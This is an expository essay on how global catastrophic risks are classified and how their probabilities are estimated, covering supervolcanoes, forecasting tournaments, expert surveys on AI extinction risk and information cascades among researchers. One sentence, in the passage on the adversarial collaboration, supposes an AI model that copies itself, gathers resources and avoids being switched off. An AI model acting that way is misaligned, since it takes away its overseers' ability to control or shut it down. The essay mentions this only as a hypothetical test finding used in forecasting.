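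One typology sorts vulnerabilities by how they arise, using ideas from law. Some come with being human, such as our need for regular food. Others result from omission, such as the lack of a warning system for supervolcanoes and the lack of public investment in foods that people could produce during a volcanic winter. Negligence covers weaknesses that societies create while pursuing something else, such as dependence on a few staple crops. People knowingly accept other vulnerabilities. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions on rebuilding New Orleans, although the city remained unsafe. People elsewhere stay in disaster zones for reasons of culture, history or livelihood.

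This turns part of a geological problem into a question of who should have acted, and gives lawyers and officials something to work on before the next eruption. Liu and colleagues worry that success against one hazard could make governments feel safe while the underlying weaknesses remained. But they concede that their approach makes the subject more complicated, and that trying to remove one weakness can create another.

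The "boring apocalypses" in Liu and colleagues' title are slow collapses in which no single event is large enough to explain the outcome. They cite historical research on fragile societies that small shocks brought down. Those collapses were regional, and people elsewhere carried on, but Liu and colleagues argue that once-separate civilisations have now merged, so a future collapse might not stay regional. This is a reason to study global collapse, though it doesn't show how likely one is.

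Beard and Hobson (2024), in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, suggest that single, sudden disasters hold our attention because they make better stories. Their example is the flood myth, in which a catastrophe comes from outside and one forewarned family survives. They contrast it with the work of Mani, Tzachor and Cole, who mapped active volcanoes alongside manufacturing centres and transport bottlenecks. The damage from an eruption does not rise steadily with its size, and a modest one near one of these sites could cause harm worldwide.

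The finding exposes a weakness in studying only supereruptions. Even leaving aside modest eruptions, those one step below supereruptions on the standard scale, at a tenth of the size, happen once or twice every thousand years, according to Willis and colleagues. That makes them 15 to 30 times as frequent as supereruptions. Still, harm can be worldwide without being a global catastrophe. When a container ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, the lost trade was worth billions of dollars, far below the $10 trillion that Bostrom and Ćirković gave as an example of catastrophic damage.

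### Risk from the system as a whole

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system will spread and bring down the rest. Researchers who apply the idea to global catastrophes treat the world's economies, governments and supply networks as a single system. They point out that this system produces many of the worst hazards, including nuclear weapons and climate change, and can also amplify outside hazards such as volcanic eruptions. On this view, global catastrophic risk is more accurately described as one risk with many contributors than as a list of separate risks.

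Connections such as trade can both protect people and endanger them. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% chance of a failed harvest in any year, independently of one another. If they don't trade, each goes hungry one year in ten, and the chance that all ten go hungry in the same year is one in ten billion. Suppose instead that they share food and can cope as long as no more than three harvests fail. Each country then goes hungry only about one year in 78, but all ten go hungry together.

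A large eruption would make matters worse because harvests would no longer fail independently. Governments might also restrict food exports to protect their own people, which usually raises prices further. The same loss of sunlight could therefore kill far more or far fewer people, depending on how governments and traders responded. The world also relies on a few grains, suppliers and exporting countries, and on fertiliser and machinery that few communities could replace. These arrangements produce plenty of food in normal years but leave fewer alternatives in bad ones.

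Researchers use the term "latent risk" for dangers that appear only after another disaster. For example, governments might offset climate change by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a volcanic eruption then caused a famine that ended the spraying, the volcanic haze would clear within a few years and the warming that the particles had masked would return quickly.

The systemic approach covers more of the factors that would determine the death toll, but it is the hardest to test. Nobody can map every connection in the world economy, and small differences in the starting conditions may lead to very different outcomes. The approach can also obscure who is responsible. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and calling nuclear war a product of the global system may distract from what those nine could do.

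The table compares the questions, experts and remedies that each approach suggests for the eruption.

| Starting point | Main question | Experts | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | How often do large eruptions happen, and how much do they cool the planet? | Volcanologists, climate modellers | Monitoring, warnings, evacuation |
| Critical system | What else could cut off food in the same way? | Crop scientists, food engineers | Food production that does not need sunlight |
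| Vulnerability and exposure | Why are people unprepared, and who could change that? | Lawyers, disaster planners | Legal duties to prepare, investment in reserves |
| Global system | How could lost harvests grow into a wider collapse? | Economists, network scientists, historians | Varied crops and suppliers, agreements to keep exports open |

### The case for keeping the list

Researchers still use the hazard approach despite these criticisms, partly because it divides the work into manageable pieces. Astronomers can count asteroids without a theory of the world economy, and others can check their count, which is a considerable advantage in a field with so little feedback. Some of the best remedies also apply to only one hazard. Deflecting an asteroid does not protect against volcanoes, but it costs far less than storing food for everyone.

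A list also lets people compare hazards. A funder who knows that the risks are connected still has to decide what to pay for, and a rough estimate for each hazard at least gives people specific figures to debate.

The objection about interactions is harder to answer. Suppose that over some period a huge eruption and a nuclear war each have a 1% chance of happening. If they are independent, the chance of both is 0.01%. If the famine after an eruption would raise the chance of war to 20%, the chance of both is 0.2%, or 20 times as high. A list could give the correct chance for each hazard, and a planner who relied on it would still badly underestimate the chance of both. Researchers can add interactions to the list, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Six hazards have 15 pairs, and 300 have nearly 45,000.

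These approaches are easier to combine than the debate over them suggests, because they suit different tasks. Dividing the subject by hazard is useful for estimating how often an event happens and finding ways to prevent it. Dividing it by critical system or vulnerability is better for estimating how many people would die and deciding what to prepare. Since supereruptions can't be prevented, most of the useful work on them concerns systems and vulnerabilities.

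### What governments and the UN adopted

Official bodies have mostly divided the subject by hazard. In 2020 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, an association of scientific organisations, published a list of 302 hazards in eight groups, ranging from geological to societal, and later added a standard description of each. The list gives governments a shared vocabulary for laws, statistics and warnings. It covers disasters of every size, however, so being listed does not mean that a hazard could threaten civilisation. In 2023 the UN office published a study of which hazards could escalate into global or existential catastrophes.

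The US Congress used a much shorter list in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which called for an assessment of six threats: artificial intelligence, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Act divided the work by hazard, but its definition of a threat, as quoted by the Washington think tank AEI, is closer to the systemic approach because it mentions "systemic failure" of infrastructure.

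RAND carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. It reviewed existing research, assigning different researchers to each hazard and another group to themes the hazards shared. For each hazard, the researchers considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They looked beyond deaths because a disaster might wreck a society without killing most of its members.

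Willis and colleagues described how each disaster might unfold rather than making probabilities the main basis for comparison. They thought the evidence on probabilities was too thin for several hazards, and the processes behind the hazards too different for a single scale to be informative. Published estimates of the chance of a nuclear war this century, for example, range from negligible to more than 80%. Describing how a disaster might unfold also helps planners see where they could intervene. The choice is defensible, but it loses much of the ease of comparison that makes a list of hazards attractive.

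They concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably continue to over the next decade. The risk from supervolcanoes and asteroids should stay the same or fall, while human activity appeared to be raising the others. For AI, they were too uncertain to say by how much. They named four influences on these trends: technological change, the quality of international governance, failures of human development, and interactions among the hazards.

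Their treatment of eruptions shows a drawback of dividing the work this way. In the individual assessments, they concentrate on direct effects, though they acknowledge that indirect ones also matter. Yet they list damage to nature as the main consequence of a supereruption, and deaths as a secondary one that follows from it. They found no credible options for preventing an eruption, and their ideas for limiting the cooling include untested ones such as containing the ash and gas with tents in the stratosphere. In their summary of remedies, they recommend stockpiling food for nuclear war, but for supervolcanoes they mention only "developing replacement resources to sustain populations", although people would need food in either case.

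The UN office and the International Science Council revised their hazard descriptions in 2025. The US law, as printed in govinfo's *Domestic Security*, a title of the US Code, required a first report to Congress by December 2023 and only one every ten years after that. RAND's assessment appeared about ten months after the first deadline, and the next report is not due until December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes, whose behaviour will hardly change in that time, but far too long for AI, the hazard about which RAND's researchers were least certain.

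## How probability estimates are produced and checked

Dividing a budget among threats requires some idea of how likely each one is, although RAND's researchers avoided comparing threats mainly by probability. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collected 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and examined how they were produced. About 45% of the sources, including every source on the danger from artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion, with no direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

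One study rated ten methods for estimating the probability of a catastrophe on four criteria: how well the method uses the limited evidence (rigour), how well it deals with uncertainty, whether a small research group could apply it (accessibility), and whether its results help people choose policies and explain them (utility).

| Method | What it needs | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
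|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Assumptions about our place in history | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Past events, or a few assumed probabilities | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Knowledge of how a system can fail | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | The same, plus how each failure affects the others | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
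| Adapted large models | A scientific model and specialists to modify it | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual judgement | One person | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Many people, ideally answering independently | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted opinions | Evidence of who judges well | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | A panel, a facilitator and time to deliberate | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
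| Prediction markets | Traders and a way to pay them | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are informal judgements and are not based on any test of which method predicts catastrophes best. Most of the methods that a small group can easily use are rated as weak.

### Counting and modelling

Analytical arguments need no data about any hazard. Estimates from versions of the doomsday argument range from a less than 2.5% chance that humanity will die out within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it will die out within the next century. Beard and colleagues see some use for such arguments in setting initial estimates, which people can revise as they find evidence.

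Extrapolation estimates probabilities from past events. Researchers can count eruptions and divide by the years covered, or fit a curve to small events and use it to estimate the chance of a very large one. The curve may not hold for events larger than those it was fitted to. A short record can also mislead. If an asteroid of some size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, a century of records has a 67% chance of containing no impact. The risk modeller Gordon Woo therefore suggests also using near misses, such as asteroids of that size that passed close by.

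For an event with no precedent, researchers sometimes multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to it. A pandemic caused by influenza research, for example, requires a laboratory infection and then a failure to contain it. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used this simple model to estimate the risk, as did the virologist Ron Fouchier, but his estimate differed from theirs by a factor of more than 10 million.

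Fault trees describe such combinations in more detail. The analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards, marking where one failure is enough and where several must happen together. Suppose an accidental missile launch requires false warnings from both a radar and a satellite, and each has a 10% chance of giving one in some period. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1%. If a false radar warning makes a false satellite warning 50% likely, perhaps because they share software, the chance of both is 5%. A Bayesian network records such dependencies and updates the result when new information arrives. By 2020 nobody had used one to study existential risk directly. Bayesian networks need many conditional probabilities, which the modeller has to guess when there is little evidence.

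Adapting a large scientific model is the highest-rated method, but few groups have the skill to do it. Researchers have adapted climate and pandemic influenza models. Most of these models were built to study less extreme outcomes, so when one predicts a catastrophe, specialists can disagree about whether the danger is real or the model has failed.

### Asking people

An individual judgement, such as Martin Rees's estimate that civilisation has even odds of surviving this century, takes very little effort to produce. A few hours of training can teach most people to state their uncertainty reliably, but few of those who published estimates reported any such training. Beard and colleagues think this is largely because experts are concerned about their reputations. An expert who admits uncertainty may seem less credible, and one who explains the reasoning gives critics something to attack.

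Averaging many opinions can cancel out individual errors if the errors are not shared. But when a survey splits a risk into separate questions, multiplying the median answers can give a misleading total. Suppose three experts put the chance of superintelligent AI at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 1%, 50% and 90%, respectively. Both medians are 50%, which multiply to 25%. But the experts' own overall estimates are 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

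Some methods give more weight to people whose past judgements were accurate. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, asked more than 2,000 people to forecast world events. Some of them, whom the project called superforecasters, were consistently more accurate than the other participants and even than professional intelligence analysts. Their advantage shrank considerably on questions about events more than a year ahead, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions.

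Structured elicitation is meant to improve expert opinions. In the Delphi technique, which RAND developed in the 1950s, experts answer questions separately, and a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their answers and reasons. The experts can then revise their answers, and anyone whose answer is far from the rest has to explain why. In the newer IDEA protocol, experts argue with each other directly before giving final estimates anonymously, and they are not pushed towards consensus.

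An interviewer's questions can greatly change experts' answers. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they tended to dismiss the idea. He then asked them for a fundamental reason why it could not happen, and what such a disease would have to be like. In the end only one still thought it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always stop it. The experts were unwilling to be quoted because they thought even discussing such events could damage their reputations.

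Prediction markets pay traders whose forecasts are correct, but nobody can collect winnings after human extinction. Traders could instead bet on related events, such as whether a large asteroid will pass closer than the Moon, but someone would still have to work out what the result implies about extinction.

Beard and colleagues wanted the field to use structured elicitation more, especially for AI. Seth Baum replied in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* that there is a trade-off between rigour and accessibility. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted this but thought the field could easily improve on both. That seems right for the easiest improvements, such as stating assumptions and giving a range, which don't require a new institute.

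### The 19% poll

For *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) asked participants at a July 2008 conference in Oxford for their best guesses about the chance of disasters before 2100. The median for human extinction from any cause was 19%, the field's best-known survey figure. The median for extinction from a single cause was 5% each for molecular nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI, 4% for all wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear war and 0.05% for a natural pandemic. The median for AI killing at least a billion people was also 5%, which suggests that many respondents thought an AI disaster on that scale would leave no survivors.

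Sandberg and Bostrom called their survey informal and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, which would make the medians too high if some people meant zero by leaving a blank. The respondents were also attending a conference on global catastrophes, and people who do so are more likely than most to worry about them.

Bostrom repeated the figure in 2012 but warned that the respondents might not represent experts more widely. Others used it less carefully. The forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* lists four sources for its estimate of about 10%, or 5–19%. One was the poll. Another was the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change, which had assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, or 9.5% a century, to help decide how much weight to give future costs. The other two were a 2016 report that cited both the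 poll and the Stern Review, and a 2018 Vox article that cited the poll for a range of "5 to 19 percent". The four sources therefore rested largely on one conference poll and one modelling assumption.

### The persuasion tournament

The largest attempt to produce better estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. They answered 59 questions, many of them for several dates. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

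The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists, where they compared reasons and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of specialists for another round of debate and revision. In the last stage, everyone could update their forecasts again.

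It is difficult to pay forecasters for accuracy when a question won't be resolved until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments work badly for this subject because feedback is slow and good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find. For long-run questions, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which pays people for predicting what other participants will forecast. They also gave prizes for written reasons that helped others forecast well. Reciprocal scoring gives people a motive to think carefully about which arguments others will find convincing, but it can't penalise a mistake that everyone shares.

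The median forecasts for 2100 were as follows. In the last two rows, the specialists are those in the field concerned.

| Outcome by 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the gap between the groups' estimates, in percentage points, was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war. As a ratio, the gap for extinction was similar for both risks, with the specialists' estimates seven to eight times as high as the other group's. People who gave high estimates for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others, so part of the disagreement was probably about how fragile the world is in general.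 The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk.

The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Extinction Tournament* compared these results with Ord's estimate of about 16%, which is 16 times the superforecasters' figure. But Ord's estimate also covers permanent tyranny and collapse without recovery, while the tournament would not count humanity as extinct even if only 6,000 people survived.

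The specialists were not a random sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the specialists dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suggested that specialists willing to spend months debating the end of the world might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, the gap between the two groups' estimates partly reflects who took part, and is weaker evidence of what specialists as a whole believe.

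### Why the argument changed so few minds

Participants had money at stake and months to persuade one another, but neither group changed the other's views much. In replies to the announcement, some blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for responses and forgetting the details, and another had wanted to set up calls to understand disagreements better. Teams also had to spread their effort over dozens of questions. One superforecaster thought many of the others had seen decades of hype about AI and regarded the recent progress as more hype.

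Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a psychological explanation for why participants still disagreed after months of sharing arguments. If they had weighed evidence as probability theory recommends, their views should have moved closer together. They may instead have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and felt freer to do so because a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for decades. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were. This evidence does not establish the explanation, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous only after 2050 would also make ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones.

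The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) summarises a smaller project in which the institute tested some of the possible causes of the disagreement. An adversarial collaboration brings opponents together to find out exactly why they disagree. At the start, the typical estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the sceptics. The 22 participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and the organisers judged that by the end they largely understood each other's arguments. The two groups' estimates still hardly converged, so poor engagement was probably not the main obstacle to agreement in the tournament.

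The organisers had also hoped to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. They asked participants how their estimates would change if particular events did or did not happen by 2030. In expectation, the best of these questions would close only about 1 percentage point of the 25-point gap. A finding by independent testers that an AI model could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off would raise the sceptics' estimate tenfold, to 1%. But the sceptics thought such a finding had only about a 1% chance of happening, so they did not expect to learn much from the question.

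The groups agreed on more than their headline estimates suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant areas. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a set of very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction and the loss of half the population, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about timing. The sceptics also seem to have expected societies to adapt, and events before 2030 are unlikely to show how well societies will adapt over a century.

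### What one outcome can prove

Scoring can't quickly decide who is right about rare events. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 and another gives 6%. If humanity survives, the first had assigned that outcome a probability of 99% and the second 94%. The evidence favours the first forecaster by

0.99 / 0.94 = 1.05 to 1.

Someone who initially trusted the two forecasters equally should now give the first a 51.3% chance of being the better guide. If the risk each forecaster estimates is spread evenly over the period from 2022, survival until 2030 favours the first by only about 1.005 to 1.

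Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 6%. It would take 58 independent non-events to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. A single event would favour the second by 6 to 1, but after an extinction nobody would be left to score the forecasts. The Brier score, the usual formula for marking forecasts, squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event. Lower scores are better. After a non-event, the first forecaster scores 0.0001 and the second 0.0036, but a forecast of 0% would have scored better than both, even if the true risk was 6%.

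One way round the problem is to score forecasters on nearer questions and hope that the same people are good at distant ones. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 separate questions in the tournament had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall, and a sample of educated members of the public did far worse. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending current trends. Such rules do well on unlikely events that do not happen and on quantities that change slowly, which many of the questions concerned. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat extending current trends.

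Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had also given probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results AI achieved on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts, respectively. Specialists had given those results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

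These results are much more informative than a non-event. The Olympiad result alone favours the specialists by 3.7 to 1. The four results combined would favour them by about 65 to 1 if they were independent. But they all depend on the same surprise, that AI improved faster than expected, so the real figure is much lower. The results also concern what AI can do, not whether it will kill anyone.

Specialists were less accurate than superforecasters on two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual total was 0.01 million. Specialists may have expected faster change in general, which would have made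 their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

The institute found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so the check gives little reason to prefer either side's estimate of extinction risk. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and specialists at 9%.

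### Newer surveys of experts

Surveys reach many more people than tournaments, though each person usually spends far less time on the answers. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a brief questionnaire sent to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers included a question about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is over three times the median because a minority gave very high figures, so a writer can alarm readers by quoting only the mean or reassure them by quoting only the median.

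*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes how researchers asked a similar question of the audience at a public event at Harvard in 2026. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, and the median was between 40% and 60%. The question differed slightly from the one in the 2008 conference poll, and AI had advanced since then, but the audience had also chosen to attend a discussion of the danger. Similar self-selection is one reason the 2008 poll could show little about expert opinion.

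Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date in one survey shifted by more than 69 years when researchers asked about the full automation of labour, instead of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The difference in meaning between the two questions is hardly large enough to explain that shift. In a public survey that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, with different examples to guide them. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected such changes to affect specialists and superforecasters less, but the tournament had not tested this.

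The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began reporting in 2025, asks experts similar questions at different times to see how events change their views. The median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The experts agreed less about particulars. One quarter gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. If AI solves one by then, the result will favour the more confident quarter by 2.7 to 1, which is much stronger evidence than a single instance of extinction not occurring can provide.

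### Whether to publish the numbers

The tournament's organisers argue that policymakers dealing with catastrophic risks already rely on forecasts, usually without stating them. A published figure is specific enough for others to dispute. Words such as "unlikely" can mean either 10% or one in a million, and the tournament would not have revealed a sixfold disagreement about extinction if participants had answered in words. Repeated surveys can also track how opinion changes, as economists' surveys do for expected inflation.

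Probability estimates also make some calculations possible. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of faster science against the chance that it will enable biological catastrophes. It treats the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for that chance, with a warning that they may still be wrong. Such a calculation needs a figure, and a forecast with reasons attached is better than a number the modeller makes up. But later writers may quote the result without the warning, as happened with the 19% figure.

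Earlier estimates can also influence new ones. The tournament showed its participants seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, four of which were exactly 5%. Some participants may have hesitated to stray far from these estimates. If so, the new forecasts partly repeat the old ones, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a forum post, set out to adopt forecasters' combined view on subjects such as synthetic biology and nuclear winter, but concluded that none of the available forecasts looked reliable.

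A more basic objection is that a single probability does not separate ignorance from chance. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die. One of its six sides is known to have a star, and three others might have one, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. Reporting both figures, which CSET calls belief and plausibility, shows how much is unknown. For AI risk, however, the two figures could be so far apart that they would not help anyone choose between policies, and experts would still have to agree on which sides of the die are blank.

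The case for publishing probability estimates is stronger than the case against, provided that each estimate is published with the exact question, the spread of answers and how the respondents were chosen. The estimates are most useful when a decision does not depend on which forecasters are right. In the tournament, specialists' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction differed by a factor of six, yet both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks.

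## Trust, deference and diversity of opinion among researchers

Some of the tournament's participants may have borrowed from earlier estimates they had seen. This is hard to avoid in a small field. A specialist in pandemics can rarely check a claim about comets or machine learning and has to rely on colleagues who can. Deference means adopting a belief because someone judged better informed holds it. It spreads knowledge with little effort, but it can make a popular opinion look better supported than it is.

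### How a group can agree on very little evidence

Suppose 100 researchers say in turn whether a danger is serious. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and each hears all the earlier answers. If the first two both answer no, the third should also answer no, even if their own evidence points to yes, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that faces the same choice and gives the same answer, so all 100 agree even though only the first two answers carry any evidence. Economists call this an information cascade.

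The first two people are both wrong 9% of the time and both right 49% of the time. If they disagree, their answers cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer in 9 cases out of 58, or about 16%. If all 100 had written down their answers before hearing anyone else's, the majority would be wrong in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases.

The group in this example goes wrong even though nobody reasons badly, because people pass on their conclusions without the evidence. Researchers can stop a cascade by explaining their reasons, but only if listeners understand them. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes newcomers who are confused by the arguments about AI but leave believing the conclusions. It gives no figure for how often this happens.

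### When deference helps

Suppose a novice answers a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and a specialist 80% of the time. When they disagree, the novice does better by deferring, because the specialist's answer is stronger evidence.

The novice also has to recognise the specialist. If the novice is just as likely to pick a confident commentator who is right only half the time, deferring gives the right answer 65% of the time, barely better than the novice's own judgement. Nobody has a record of predicting extinctions that people can check, as they can a weather forecaster's, so novices have to choose experts largely by reputation, credentials and the quality of their arguments.

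Deference causes a different problem when other people count the resulting opinions as independent. Suppose a specialist's evidence favours a claim by 4 to 1, and two colleagues endorse the claim only because the specialist does. A reader who mistakes these for three separate assessments will multiply the odds and get 64 to 1, or 98% confidence, when the evidence supports only 4 to 1, or 80%. The higher figure would be correct if the colleagues had reached the same conclusion through their own, equally reliable research.

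The reader can't tell which figure is right unless the colleagues explain how they reached their views. Effective altruists therefore often distinguish between an "independent impression", what someone would think based only on their own assessment, and an "all-things-considered" belief, which also takes account of what others think. Someone can act on their all-things-considered belief while telling colleagues their independent impression.

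### What a consensus is worth

Most real opinions are neither fully independent nor simply copied. Suppose *n* judges are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Averaging *n* independent estimates divides the variance of the error, a measure of its typical size, by *n*. When the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single judge. The group is therefore worth

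*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. With 100 judges and a correlation of 0.3, that is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation between errors | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A group of judges can never be equivalent to more than 1/*r* independent opinions, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. At a correlation of 0.3, adding 900 judges to the first 100 adds less than a tenth of an independent opinion. Adding one equally reliable outsider, whose errors are unrelated to the group's, adds one full independent opinion if the reader gives the outsider about 31 times the weight of each insider. Even an outsider whose errors have ten times the variance adds more than the 900 insiders. This is a numerical version of Longino's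 case for criticism from people with different assumptions.

The formula depends on whether people make the same errors, not on whether they agree, since experts may agree because they are all correct. Measuring the correlation between errors requires knowing the true answers, so nobody can measure it for forecasts of extinction, and the 0.3 here is only an illustration. The tournament's short-run questions offer a hint about it. The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's, so some errors cancelled out. But specialists and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, so they shared some errors.

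Two studies give some evidence of how much opinions vary in AI safety. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts what they expected to happen and which research would help most, and told them to defer to others as little as possible. The experts disagreed more than the interviewer had expected, though they were not a representative sample. *From Paperclips to Bombs*, a study of 884 posts on the forum LessWrong from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release, found that two different ways of describing AI risk coexisted there. Neither study supports the idea that everyone in AI safety thinks alike. But people who disagree about research priorities may still share a mistaken assumption, and neither study measured how far their errors overlap.

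### When faster sharing misleads a group

Publishing evidence instead of bare conclusions prevents a cascade, but the philosopher of science Kevin Zollman found that sharing evidence can also lead a group to the wrong conclusion. In simulations he published in 2007 and 2010, scientists repeatedly use whichever of two methods looks better to them, then update their beliefs on their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results settled on a method faster than groups in which each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, but they chose the worse method more often.

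This happens because the scientists learn only about methods that somebody is using. Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients. Ten doctors are 75% confident that a new one cures 60%, and think that otherwise it cures 40%. In fact it cures 60%. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The doctors start at odds of 3 to 1, so if failures ever outnumber successes by three, they will give up the new treatment and learn nothing more about it.

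If the doctors treat one patient at a time and share every result immediately, the chance that they ever give up is (2/3)<sup>3</sup>, or about 30%. If they work separately, each has a 30% chance of giving up, but the chance that all ten give up is about 5 in a million. The doctors who carry on can later persuade the rest. Never sharing results would be worse, because about three of the ten would never find out that they were wrong.

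Zollman used stomach ulcers as a historical example. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients, and most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. Zollman also found that stubborn scientists can keep a neglected idea under consideration, but that stubbornness combined with slow communication can prevent a group from ever agreeing.

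Later work narrowed the result. In 2017 Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tried many more settings and found that sharing did harm only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, small samples and methods of nearly equal quality. In the doctors' case, for example, the chance that they wrongly give up falls from 30% to about 13% if each of the ten treats one patient before they share results. If, in addition, the new treatment's two possible cure rates are 80% and 20%, and the true rate is 80%, the chance falls below 1%. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja found that the result also depended on several other assumptions.

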